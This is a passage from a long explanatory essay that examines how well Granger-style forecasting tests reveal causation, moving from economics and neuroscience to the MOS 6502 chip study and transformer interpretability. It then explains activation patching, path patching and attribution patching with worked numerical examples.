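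Hoover notes that conditions like these are common in economic control problems. Reiss, in *Suppes’ Probabilistic Theory of Causality and Causal Inference in Economics*, gives the example of a policy that becomes statistically independent of inflation because it successfully stabilises inflation.

The rudder's past positions can be useless for forecasting even if the helmsman is imperfect. If his hand jerks at random and moves the rudder a little, each jerk affects the ship at once, so past jerks don't help forecast its course. *Granger Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, a rejoinder to Granger, allowed for imperfect control and for governments that have different information from the public or a faulty model of the economy. It still concluded that the tests give no information about whether a policy is effective. The ship example suggests that this is a little too strong, because if the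 helmsman always underestimated the rudder's delayed effect, the rudder's past positions would help forecast the ship's course again.

### Anticipation

People act on what they expect, so the effects of an event can show up before the event does, as when people carry umbrellas before it rains. Econlib summarises the Keynesian answer to Friedman as saying that people hold more money when they expect their income to rise, so money rises before income even though income is the cause. Maziarz gives the example of firms that expect inflation and stock up while prices are still low. Their purchases rise before prices do, so a Granger test would suggest that the purchases cause the inflation.

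The firms formed their expectations from earlier information, so no cause here comes after its effect. If we could control for that information, the purchases would no longer improve the forecast. This is the same reply as the one about the weatherman, but it is harder to carry out because economists rarely have a record of what people expected. Leamer wanted governments to collect one, though he knew that colleagues found the idea funny.

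Expectations can also make a real effect hard to measure. Suppose investment jumps after the government introduces a tax credit. If firms thought the credit was temporary, they may have hurried investments they would have made anyway. If they thought it was permanent, the jump may be only the start of a much larger response. Leamer argues that an econometrician without data on expectations could not tell which had happened, and so could not predict what a new credit would do.

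It is less clear how often anticipation has actually reversed the result of a test. Maziarz cites one possible case, a finding that unemployment Granger-causes total spending, where theory predicts the opposite. But a study that used survey data on expected prices found evidence against the idea that people forecast rationally. The survey was a crude measure, because respondents said only whether they expected prices to rise, fall or stay the same, and the researcher converted "a little higher" into 2%.

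### What each result is compatible with

Maziarz combined these problems into a list of what each result of a pair of Granger tests could mean to someone who knows nothing else about the subject.

| Result of the two tests | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| X forecasts Y, but Y does not forecast X | X causes Y; Y causes X, and people anticipate Y; one affects the other within a single sampling interval; the two have a common cause; the two series drift together; the relationship is non-linear; the samples are too far apart |
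| Each forecasts the other | One affects the other within a single sampling interval; the two have a common cause |
| Neither forecasts the other | There is no causal relation; the effect is non-linear; the effect is indirect; one affects the other within a single sampling interval, and the series drift |

The list's middle row omits the possibility that X and Y really do affect each other. The top row omits the helmsman's case, in which the ship's direction forecasts the rudder but not the other way round, although each affects the other. Which row a pair of variables falls in can also depend on the version of the test, because some versions reject the null hypothesis more often than others on the same data.

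The explanations within a row are not equally likely. In simulations that Maziarz cites, forecasting between two series with a common cause worked in both directions more often than in only one, so a two-way result should make us suspect a common cause.

Maziarz concludes that without prior knowledge, no result of the test has any "epistemic utility". This seems too strong, because almost any evidence is compatible with several explanations and can still favour some of them over others. Maziarz also accepts that researchers can detect or remove some of the problems, such as non-linearity and series that drift together. But most people want the test to show the direction of causation, and no row of the table lets us infer that from the test alone.

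### Replies in defence of the test

Granger's best-known reply was that he could define his terms as he liked. In 1977 he and Paul Newbold had conceded that "cause" might be too strong and "temporally related" might be better, but they kept "cause" because it was simple. By 1980 Granger was arguing that nobody would gain anything if he replaced the word with "oshkosh" or "snerd". Leamer compared him to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that "glory" means "a nice knock-down argument", and suggested that by this reasoning "fool's causation" would be an equally good name for precedence.

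Granger's reply shows that he made no logical error, since a statement that is true under his definition does not become false because other people use the word differently. But the reply does not help a government that reads "money causes income" and adjusts the money supply. The choice of word also makes some difference, because few people would base a policy on the same finding if it used a made-up word such as "snerds" instead of "causes".

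In 1988 Granger gave a more substantial reply, quoted by Maziarz, that researchers should consider causation only between variables for which they already have some reason to think it likely. This rules out the weather forecasts, since nobody seriously thinks they cause rain. But Granger thereby concedes Leamer's main point, that the causal conclusion depends on prior theory. His reply also doesn't settle the dispute over money and income, where both camps had reasons for their beliefs. Nor does it help with the helmsman, where we have every reason to believe the rudder has an effect but the test still doesn't detect one.

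Other economists defended precedence tests as summary statistics, like averages. On this view, a test describes a fact about the data without assuming a theory, and rival theories then have to explain that fact. Leamer praised a 1982 study by Orley Ashenfelter and David Card that worked this way. They first established how wages, prices, unemployment and interest rates move over time, then examined how well competing models could explain those movements.

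This defence holds for both the supply and demand model and the helmsman because it makes no causal claim. A theory in which the rudder steers the ship can also explain why the rudder fails to predict the ship's direction. Sims's 1972 result was a fact of this kind, which any account of money and income had to reproduce. The choice of controls is still a problem. Each set of controls gives a different test, and a researcher needs some theory to decide which of the vast number of possible tests to report.

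The philosopher Nancy Cartwright, quoted in Reading the Markets' *A critique of Granger causality* (2010), objected that inferring causation this way requires extremely strong premises. She treats Granger causality as a deductive argument: if X still predicts Y after we have ruled out every other source of the dependence, then X must cause Y. The argument is valid, but the researcher has to control for every possible source of variation. If we are sure of nine premises but have strong reason to deny the tenth, we can be no more certain of the conclusion than of the tenth.

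Reading the Markets also reports Kevin Hoover's reply that people who use such arguments know the premises are fallible. Cartwright calls an argument a "clincher" if it proves its conclusion and a "voucher" if it only supports it, and Hoover held that in practice every clincher is a voucher. Reading the Markets objects that "X Granger-causes Y" and "in my judgment X Granger-causes Y" are very different claims.

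Hoover seems to be right about ordinary uncertainty. A researcher who has included the most plausible common causes, and still finds that X improves the forecast, has some evidence that X affects Y, even though an unknown common cause might exist. This evidence weakens quickly as the number of assumptions grows. Ten independent premises that are each 95% likely have only about a 60% chance of all being true. Hoover's reply also doesn't help when we have a specific reason to think a premise is false, such as when a central bank adjusts the money supply in response to its own forecasts of income.

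Leamer held a similar position. He wrote that we are better off acting as if correlation implied causation than ignoring all nonexperimental data, because such inferences are right often enough. How much to trust one depends partly on how often similar inferences have proved right when tested. In medicine, many correlations between health and exposure to some substance have proved to be causal, which makes a new one, such as a link between coffee and heart disease, more credible. Economists have hardly any such record, because governments rarely change one thing on purpose to see what happens. Interpretability researchers can build one by changing the signal and running the network again, which lets them check as many of their forecasting results as they like.

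## How have forecasting tests been applied to brains, chips and neural networks?

Neuroscientists who study the human brain face much the same problem as economists. They can record activity for hours but can seldom change one region's activity and see what happens in another. Many have therefore used Granger's test to work out which regions influence which.

Neuroscientists also have terms that separate forecasting from influence. In *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, Friston, Moran and Seth (2013) use "functional connectivity" for statistical dependence between the activity of two regions and "effective connectivity" for the influence of one region on another. They class Granger causality and transfer entropy as measures of "directed functional connectivity", because these measures relate one region's present to another's past but still describe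 only a dependence between recordings. Researchers can study effective connectivity with dynamic causal modelling, in which they write equations for how hidden neural activity in each region drives the others and produces the recorded signals, then compare how well rival sets of equations explain the data. The survey *Brain Connectivity Analysis* uses the terms differently, putting Granger methods under effective connectivity, although it also describes them as building on functional connectivity.

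One group studying anaesthesia found that Granger causality between the front and back of the cingulate cortex rose when people lost consciousness. Another group later applied dynamic causal modelling to the same question and found that models with a hidden source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, did better than models built only from the recorded cortical signals. A Granger test on the cortical recordings can't control for activity in the thalamus, because that activity wasn't recorded.

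Functional MRI adds a timing problem because it measures blood oxygen, which lags behind neural activity by an amount that varies between regions. The region that acts first may therefore not be the one whose signal changes first. Friston and colleagues report simulations in which the test worked despite these differences, but not when the scans were also infrequent and noisy.

Researchers rarely know the true connections, so they can't easily tell how often these analyses are right. *Robustness and fault tolerance make brains harder to study* (Srinivasan and Stevens, 2011) discusses a study of neural circuits in which the mechanisms that keep a circuit working when its properties change also made the Granger analysis fail.

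### A chip whose wiring is known

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor from the Apple I. The simulation they used reproduces the state of all 3,510 transistors. They had it start up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

For the Granger analysis, Jonas and Kording imitated brain recordings by averaging the switching of transistors over each of five regions and smoothing the result. Two regions were parts of the decoder, which turns instructions into control signals. The other three contained the registers, which hold the numbers in use; the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic; and the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. They then tested whether each region's activity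 helped to forecast another's, using 20 past values and controlling for the remaining regions.

Some of the links were correct. The decoder does affect the status bits, and the registers do affect the accumulator. But in Donkey Kong the analysis also linked the two parts of the decoder, which work independently. Both presumably respond to the same instructions, which would make one a good predictor of the other. In Pitfall the analysis showed no link from the accumulator to the registers, although the chip has one. It may have missed this link partly because the recordings were short (100 stretches of a millisecond each), and a connection can only show up if the chip uses it during the recording.

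For the lesion analysis, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. With 1,560 of the transistors, no game started. Another 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one, while 1,565 made no difference. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which Donkey Kong happens to need before its first frame and the other games do not. The lesions did show that the game's start-up depends on each of these transistors, which is claim (c). But a neuroscientist who concluded that they were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong, so claim (d) fails. The 1,565 harmless lesions don't show that the chip has no use for those transistors, since a fault might matter later in the game or in a different program. Jonas and Kording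 thought they would learn much more from lesions if they could also control exactly which code the chip was running.

The Granger analysis misidentified some connections, while the lesions showed real effects that were easy to misinterpret. Neither method came close to recovering the engineer's description, in which the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Granger analysis used blurred regional averages, while the lesions targeted single transistors. Researchers who study artificial neural networks don't have this limitation because they can record every activation exactly.

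### Layers as time

A Granger test requires a before and an after, which in a transformer can mean either lower and higher layers or earlier and later tokens.

The test is trivial when applied to the text itself. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) points out that a language model's prompt meets Granger's definition at every step of generation, as long as it changes the probabilities of the next token at all. This is true of every working language model, so it doesn't show how a particular one works. To learn that, researchers have to apply the test to signals inside the network.

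The most explicit proposals for doing this with layers come from an online catalogue of 58 tests, Mechanistic Validity's *Instruments*. The tests are meant for claims about circuits, a circuit being a set of components and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of a behaviour. Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy* scores the link from a component $X$, such as an attention head, to a component $Y$ in a later layer by

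$$T_{X \to Y} = I(Y; X \mid \text{Pa}(Y) \setminus X)$$

This is the amount by which $X$ reduces our uncertainty about $Y$ once we know all the other "parents" of $Y$, meaning the components up to $Y$'s layer that could influence it. A researcher records the activations on a set of prompts and estimates the score for every pair. They repeat the estimates on many bootstrap samples, drawn at random from the original data, and keep the links that appear in more than a chosen fraction of the samples. Finally, they compare the resulting graph with a circuit found by intervention, using the structural Hamming distance, which counts the links on which two graphs differ. A07 describes this comparison but gives no measured distances.

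The bootstrap step removes links that depend on a few odd prompts, but not links that come from a common cause, because those would appear in almost every sample. Mechanistic Validity states that the method cannot distinguish causation from confounding by unobserved variables. The method is meant to find candidates with little computation, and researchers then check them by activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another run. According to the paper, testing every pair by intervention takes a number of experiments that grows with the square of the number of components. That is true for finding which components affect each other directly. But if we only want to know whether changing one component changes another, a single run with the first one altered shows the effect on every later component.

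Estimating the scores is also difficult. The example command for A07 uses 40 prompts. In GPT-2 small, which interpretability researchers often study, a head in the last layer has 132 heads in earlier layers to control for. Even a linear regression could not estimate 132 coefficients from 40 prompts with one reading each. Mechanistic Validity's *Information-Theoretic Evidence* warns generally that such measures can be badly biased when the activations have many dimensions. It also describes a component that receives information about the task but never passes it on, which would score well without affecting the output.

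A more basic problem with controlling for everything is that the input determines every activation in the network. If the controls include the tokens' initial vectors, they already determine $X$, so $X$ adds no information and scores zero, whether or not it affects $Y$. Scores above zero therefore arise only because the controls are incomplete or the estimates are imperfect. Granger excluded this situation with an axiom against redundant variables.

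### What is an attention head's past?

Mechanistic Validity's *C07 — Granger Causality* stays closer to the original test and controls for the past of the component that is being forecast. If $A_i^\ell$ is the activation of head $i$ in layer $\ell$, then head $i$ Granger-causes head $j$ in a later layer $m$ if

$$\text{Var}(A_j^m \mid A_j^{m-1}) > \text{Var}(A_j^m \mid A_j^{m-1}, A_i^\ell)$$

The formula treats head $j$ in layer $m-1$ as an earlier state of head $j$ in layer $m$, but these are different heads with separate weights, and they may do unrelated things. Renumbering the heads within a layer would not change what the network computes, but it could change the test's result.

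Using the residual stream as the head's past does not help much. A head's output is an exact function of the residual stream at the tokens it can attend to, so if we control for the stream at all those tokens, $X$ again cannot improve the forecast. A feature in the residual stream is a better choice for $Y$, because we can measure the strength of the same direction before and after each layer. We would then test whether A helps to forecast what the next layer adds to B. This still assumes that the direction means the same thing in both layers.

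The direction of a result also tells us little when layer depth stands in for time. A later layer cannot affect an earlier one within a single run, so we know which way any influence must go before we collect data. Yet Mechanistic Validity's *C03 — Transfer Entropy* treats a high score from $X$ to $Y$ and a low score from $Y$ to $X$ as "genuine directed flow". C03 also says that when two heads are correlated because they read the same residual stream, transfer entropy identifies which one informs the other. C07 contradicts this, correctly warning that common inputs from the residual stream can confound the test. The earlier head can improve the forecast of the later one even if neither informs the other.

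Four of the catalogue's entries name the same program, 07_ocse.py, but describe it differently:

- A07 describes an estimate of conditional mutual information, repeated on bootstrap samples.
- C07 describes a measure of how well natural variation in one component predicts another.
- C03 describes a measure of how perturbations to one component spread to later ones.
- Mechanistic Validity's *C08 — Observational Causal Sensitivity Estimation* describes a gradient multiplied by a variance or, where gradients are too expensive, the share of variance that a regression explains.

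These are different kinds of evidence. Perturbing a component is an intervention. A gradient is computed from the network's weights and shows how the target would respond to a very small change in the component. It therefore approximates an intervention, and a common cause of the component and the target cannot produce it. A regression only measures association. Users would have to read the program's code to know what a high score means. The catalogue's overview adds to the confusion by listing the Granger entry under "causal" tests, which it defines as tests that intervene.

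### Tokens as time

A feature does have a past across tokens, because we can measure the same feature at every token in a text. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, built a model of how features at one layer relate to each other over time. Like an SAE, it rewrites each activation vector in terms of features. It also fits an equation for the strength $z_{t,i}$ of feature $i$ at token $t$:

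$$z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau}\sum_{j} B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_{j} M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i}$$

The coefficients $B$ relate feature $i$ to feature $j$ $\tau$ tokens earlier, and $M$ relates features at the same token. The last term is noise. Without $M$, the model would be a vector autoregression like those of Sims, and a non-zero $B$ would mean that feature $j$ Granger-causes feature $i$, with all the other features as controls.

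The model assumes that all these relations are linear and stay the same throughout the text, that noise is independent across features, and that same-token relations do not form loops. An early version of the paper used an existing theorem to argue that the features and their relations could be recovered from the data. In the final conference version, Song and colleagues explain that this theorem does not apply because one of its conditions cannot hold in a linear model. They instead prove a weaker result, which recovers individual features only if the same-token relations have a particular sparse structure. It also requires no more features than activation dimensions. Most of the paper's examples use 3,072 features from a network with 768 dimensions, so the new result does not cover them.

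On artificial data generated from the equation, with up to 1,024 dimensions, the recovered features correlated at about 0.9 with the true ones. Song and colleagues then turned to text with known patterns, such as court opinions, which often begin with "APPEALS" and end with "AFFIRMED". They took the strongest relation between features that were active only in such text and divided its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For court opinions the result was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features. The scores were 8.63 and 0.94 for XML, and 2.66 and 0.74 for emails. The gap may come partly from training, which penalises non-zero coefficients and so shrinks the standard deviation.

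Song and colleagues applied the method to Pythia-160M, a small language model, with delays of up to 20 tokens. It produced relations that make sense. Words such as "senate" precede formal verbs such as "deny" (a coefficient of 0.99), and adjectives of nationality precede the nouns they describe (0.81). The researchers call these relations causal. They steered the model with individual features to check that they had recovered real concepts, but this did not test the relations between features.

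The delayed relations cannot be causal, because of how a transformer is structured. An activation in layer 8 can affect layer 9 and above at later tokens, but not layer 8 at those tokens, because layer 8 takes its input from layer 7. All the features in the fitted model come from a single layer, and the text was fixed in advance, so changing the "appeals" feature at one token would leave the "affirmed" feature unchanged at later tokens. One may forecast the other simply because judges write the words in that order. The forecast might also reflect a real influence between related features in lower layers, but we cannot tell which from the fitted coefficients.

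In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) ran a similar-looking test that answers a different question. To an ordinary SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector at each token, they added the strengths of the same features some tokens earlier, each multiplied by a fitted weight, and measured how much of the remaining error this removed on held-out text. In both Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, the earlier features removed some of the error, but less the further back they came from. The improvement disappeared when the earlier features were taken from a jumble of sentences from unrelated documents.

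Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee recommended comparing errors on new data with and without past values, and this test follows that approach. But each feature could contribute only along its own direction, so the test shows that features persist, not that one feature forecasts another.

A Granger test of whether A helps predict B has to control for enough of B's own past, so it matters how slowly B fades. Luo and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder that learns this rate for each feature. Most features fade quickly, but one with a persistence of 0.99 per token would still retain 82% of an activation's contribution after 20 tokens. If B fades that slowly, a test that includes only its last 20 values doesn't control for enough of its past.

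### Relations that change along the text

The standard Granger test assumes that the series are stationary. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, tested whether the activations of two language models are stationary. They found that the correlation between activations a given number of tokens apart depends on where in the text the tokens are, and that the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grows through the text. Neither happened in artificial data that they constructed to be stationary.

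This can mislead a Granger test in two ways. If A helps to forecast B near the start of a text but not later, a regression on all the tokens together gives an average that may be wrong at every position. And two features that both strengthen as a text goes on can seem to forecast each other, as drifting economic series do. Economists deal with drift by analysing changes instead of levels, but this does not help when the relationship itself changes. Interpretability researchers can do better by running the network on thousands of texts and comparing activations at the same positions, for example using activations at token 90 to forecast those at token 100 in each text.

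Lubana and colleagues also report that the preceding 500 tokens can explain up to 80% of the variance in an activation vector. This figure doesn't measure forecast accuracy, because they projected each vector onto the space spanned by the earlier ones. That method uses the vector being explained to choose the best combination of earlier vectors, while forecasting requires fixing the weights before that vector is known.

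### Explainers that borrow Granger's name

Some methods that cite Granger do not use his test at all. Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, wanted to measure how much each input to a model, such as a patch of an image, matters to its output. They refer to Granger's definition and score input $i$ by

$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \mathcal{L}(y, \hat f(X \setminus \{i\})) - \mathcal{L}(y, \hat f(X))$$

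where $\hat f$ is the model, $y$ is the correct answer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a measure of error. To remove an input, they replace it with zero or with its average value. They then train a second network to predict the scores, so that explaining a new case does not require masking every input in turn.

The formula resembles Granger's comparison of errors with and without $X$. But an economist who leaves out $X$ fits a new regression to the same records, and nothing in the economy changes. Schwab and Karlen keep the model as it is and change its input, which is an intervention. They argue that Granger's assumptions hold here because a model's inputs always come before its output and nothing else affects the output. Those facts make the masking experiment easy to interpret, but they do not make it a forecasting test. The same applies to "Granger-causal attentive mixtures of experts",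 the earlier method by Schwab, Djordje Miladinovic and Karlen on which the score is based.

Mechanistic Validity cites *CXPlain* (by Schwab and Karlen, but miscredited there to "Schwab & Bhatt") in support of its observational tests. The citation is misleading because the scores in *CXPlain* come from masking inputs, which is an intervention. The scores also depend on what replaces the masked input. Setting a patch of a photograph to zero turns it black, and the model's output may change because of the black square as well as the loss of the original content.

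## How does activation patching test whether one signal affects another?

Overwriting an activation with zero can give misleading results because later layers may never have received a zero from that part of the network. Activation patching avoids this problem by inserting the value the activation takes when the same network processes a similar input. The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause reaches its effect. Jesse Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to language models in a 2020 study of gender bias.

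### Two prompts and three runs

Suppose we want to know where a language model holds the information that makes it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain the procedure with a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and we save its activations.
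2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and we record its output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but we overwrite one activation with its saved value from the clean run and let the run continue.

Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score called a logit. A common measure of the result is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Say this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The normalised effect of the patch is then

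$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = 0.75$$

So changing this one activation restores three-quarters of the model's preference for "Paris". A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the preference, and a negative score means it pushed the model further towards "Rome". Researchers usually repeat the third run for every layer and token position. The scores don't have to add up to 1, because the same information passes through many layers and a patch at any of them may restore most of the preference.

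*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without technical training do activation patching by dragging. In the paper's example, the user drags the vector at "Tower" in layer 20 onto the Colosseum prompt, and the model's answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that activations from "The Louvre is in" would reveal which parts of the model deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would reveal those that deal with the language. A component that does the same thing on both prompts, such as one that registers that a place name should come next, will not show up.

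### Restoring and corrupting

In the example, we restore a clean activation in a corrupted run. We could also put a corrupted activation, from the Colosseum prompt, into the clean Eiffel Tower run to see whether the model stops outputting "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that the two tests can give different answers. Suppose a component C produces the right answer, and C depends on two earlier components, A and B.

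| How C works | Restore A alone in the corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | The answer returns | No effect, because B is still clean |

Restoring A tests whether A is sufficient to bring the answer back, and corrupting A tests whether A is necessary to keep it. Restoring A can leave the output unchanged even when A holds relevant information. If A and another signal feed an AND gate, for example, restoring A alone changes nothing because the other signal is still corrupted. Lincroft and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude from an unchanged output that the relevant information was somewhere else.

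Restoring a component can also restore the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head and both input words are still corrupted, because the neuron's saved value from the clean run already includes their effects. Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the answer, so here only the corruption test finds the whole circuit.

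### What to insert and what to measure

Ablation removes a signal instead of swapping it for a chosen alternative. The simplest version sets the activation to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers rely on the activation's usual level, so they used its average over many similar prompts instead. If a head always outputs a name, the average removes information about which name it is but keeps the fact that it is a name. Because the network may never compute that average value itself, some researchers insert the value from a randomly chosen input, which is always realistic but brings in unrelated information. Patching from a matched prompt gives the most control, since it changes only what differs between the two prompts.

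In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring the MLPs around layer 16 had by far the largest effect. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the noise with a matched prompt, which names a different subject, this peak was only a half to a fifth as high. They suspect that noise disrupts the network in ways that ordinary text does not. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, matched prompts gave a sharper peak than noise. Researchers have since largely switched from noise to matched prompts.

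The result also depends on how the output is measured. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and their test missed a head that lowers it. They found the head when they measured the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. But the logit difference can rise merely because a patch damages the model and makes it less sure of the wrong answer, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

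### Patching A and reading B

A forecasting result is about two internal signals, A and B, so the matching test is whether changing A changes B, which is claim (b). We patch A, let the network continue, and measure B. Measuring the output instead tests whether the model's behaviour depends on A, which is claim (c). This is a poor substitute because changing A can change B without changing the output, and can change the output by a route that does not involve B.

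When A is a feature, we want to change its strength and leave the rest of the activation vector alone. If $v$ is the feature's direction (with length 1), $h$ the vector in the current run and $h'$ the vector from the other prompt, the patched vector is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

We then compare the strength of B with and without the patch. In the earlier example, where C drives both A and B, patching A would not change the strength of B, however well A forecasts it.

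*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* describes a test of this kind that set each SAE feature in a layer to zero in turn and recorded how much every feature in the next layer changed. On the prompt "Copyright (C", this revealed a chain of features across several layers that respond to text inside parentheses. On a different prompt, the model gave a closing parenthesis a probability of 42.2%, and removing the chain reduced that probability to about zero. Removing one arbitrary feature from each of the same layers reduced it by only 3 percentage points.

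Some of these links may be a single signal persisting from one layer to the next. The residual stream carries a direction forward until a layer deletes it, so removing "inside parentheses" in layer 5 will weaken a similar feature in layer 6 even if layer 6 computes nothing from it. To test whether a layer computes signal B from signal A, we should patch A and measure the change in what that layer adds to B.

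*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) applied the method to a network trained on gene activity instead of text. It removed each of 4,065 features in layer 5 and counted a link whenever a feature in one of three later layers changed consistently and by more than half a standard deviation. It found 1,393,850 links, about 343 per feature. An earlier study of 30 selected features had found 52,116 links, about 1,700 per feature, which suggests that the features researchers choose to study can be far better connected than most.

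These are averages, and a feature's effect may differ from one text to another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes checking this by removing the same feature in different contexts and comparing the downstream changes.

### Total and direct effects

A may affect B by several routes. Suppose that raising A by 1 adds 3 to B directly but also lowers another signal, M, by 2, and that M is added to B. Ordinary patching lets M change, so it measures the total effect of A on B, which is 3 − 2 = 1. The direct effect, with M held at its original value, is 3. If M fell by 3 instead, the total effect would be zero, but the direct effect would still be 3.

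If a researcher controls for M when forecasting B from A, the forecast should be compared with an intervention that holds M fixed. If the forecast doesn't control for M, the total effect is the better comparison.

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure direct effects. To test the direct effect of head A on a later head B, a researcher first runs the model on the original prompt, but replaces A's output with its output on another prompt and holds all the attention heads in between at their original values. This gives the input that B would receive if only the direct route had changed. The researcher then runs the original prompt again, gives B that input, and lets everything after B respond. This works because the residual stream is a sum, so the researcher can change one term in the input to a single component. Which effects count as direct depends on what the researcher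 holds fixed. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs respond, so their direct effects include routes through MLPs.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended activation patching to sets of paths and used it to test an explanation of induction heads, which continue a repeated phrase. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", such a head makes "athan" more likely. On the standard account, an earlier head marks each token with the one before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find what followed "N" last time. The researchers fed text from unrelated documents into every path to the induction heads that this account treats as irrelevant, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. On their scale, 100% means no change and 0% means as much change as corrupting every path through those heads. In a two-layer model,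 the standard account scored 28.2%, so it was partly right but left out more than half of what these heads do. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the score to 48.6%.

### The circuit for indirect objects

The best-known result of path patching is Wang and colleagues' account of how GPT-2 small completes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Mary", the indirect object. On average, the model's logit for the correct name is 3.56 higher than its logit for the other name.

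Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced each attention head's direct contribution to the logits, in turn, with its value from a prompt containing three unrelated names. Three heads contributed strongly to the right answer. These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. The researchers then found four earlier heads that affect where the name movers attend. When they patched the paths from these four heads, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary". Because they measured the change in later heads' attention, this tests one internal signal's effect on another. Further back, they found heads that detect that "John" has appeared twice.

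The full circuit contains 26 heads in seven groups. It retained 87% of the logit difference when everything else in the attention layers was set to its average.

Wang and colleagues also removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had taken over the copying. The name movers and their backups behave like an OR gate, so removing the name movers makes them look almost irrelevant, although they do most of the copying in an ordinary run. Path patching had found them because it holds the other heads fixed, which stops the backups from responding. Other parts may also be easy to miss. A search for sets of heads whose removal affects the circuit and the whole model differently found gaps of up to 3.09 in the logit difference, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference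 of 3.56.

The task is still a standard testbed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used SAE features to study the roughly 20% of prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. But researchers have largely stopped tracing circuits of whole heads by hand. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) automated the search. They built circuits out of SAE features, plus separate components for the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 of these components explained most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500. The circuits are still hard to read in full. An 86-component circuit, kept small enough to label by hand, explained only 21% of the behaviour.

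### Estimating effects from gradients

Patching one activation at a time is too slow for the largest searches. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which gives the rate at which a measure $M$ changes as each activation changes:

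$$\text{estimated effect} = \nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$$

Here $a$ is the activation in the current run and $a'$ is its value on the other prompt. Computing this for every activation takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the gradient calculation used in training. $M$ can be the strength of a feature instead of a logit difference. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) used this version to search nearly 600,000 SAE features in Pythia-70M for those that increase one chosen later feature.

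The estimate assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the change. This is often untrue of attention. If a head divides its attention between two tokens, its attention to the first is an S-shaped function of a score. At a score of 6, the attention is 0.998 and the curve is almost flat, so the gradient gives an estimated drop of about 0.02 if the score is lowered to −1, but the actual drop is 0.73. Kramár and colleagues fixed this by recalculating the attention exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it.

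They also found errors when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% gives −9.9 and a total of 0.1, which could make an important component look negligible.

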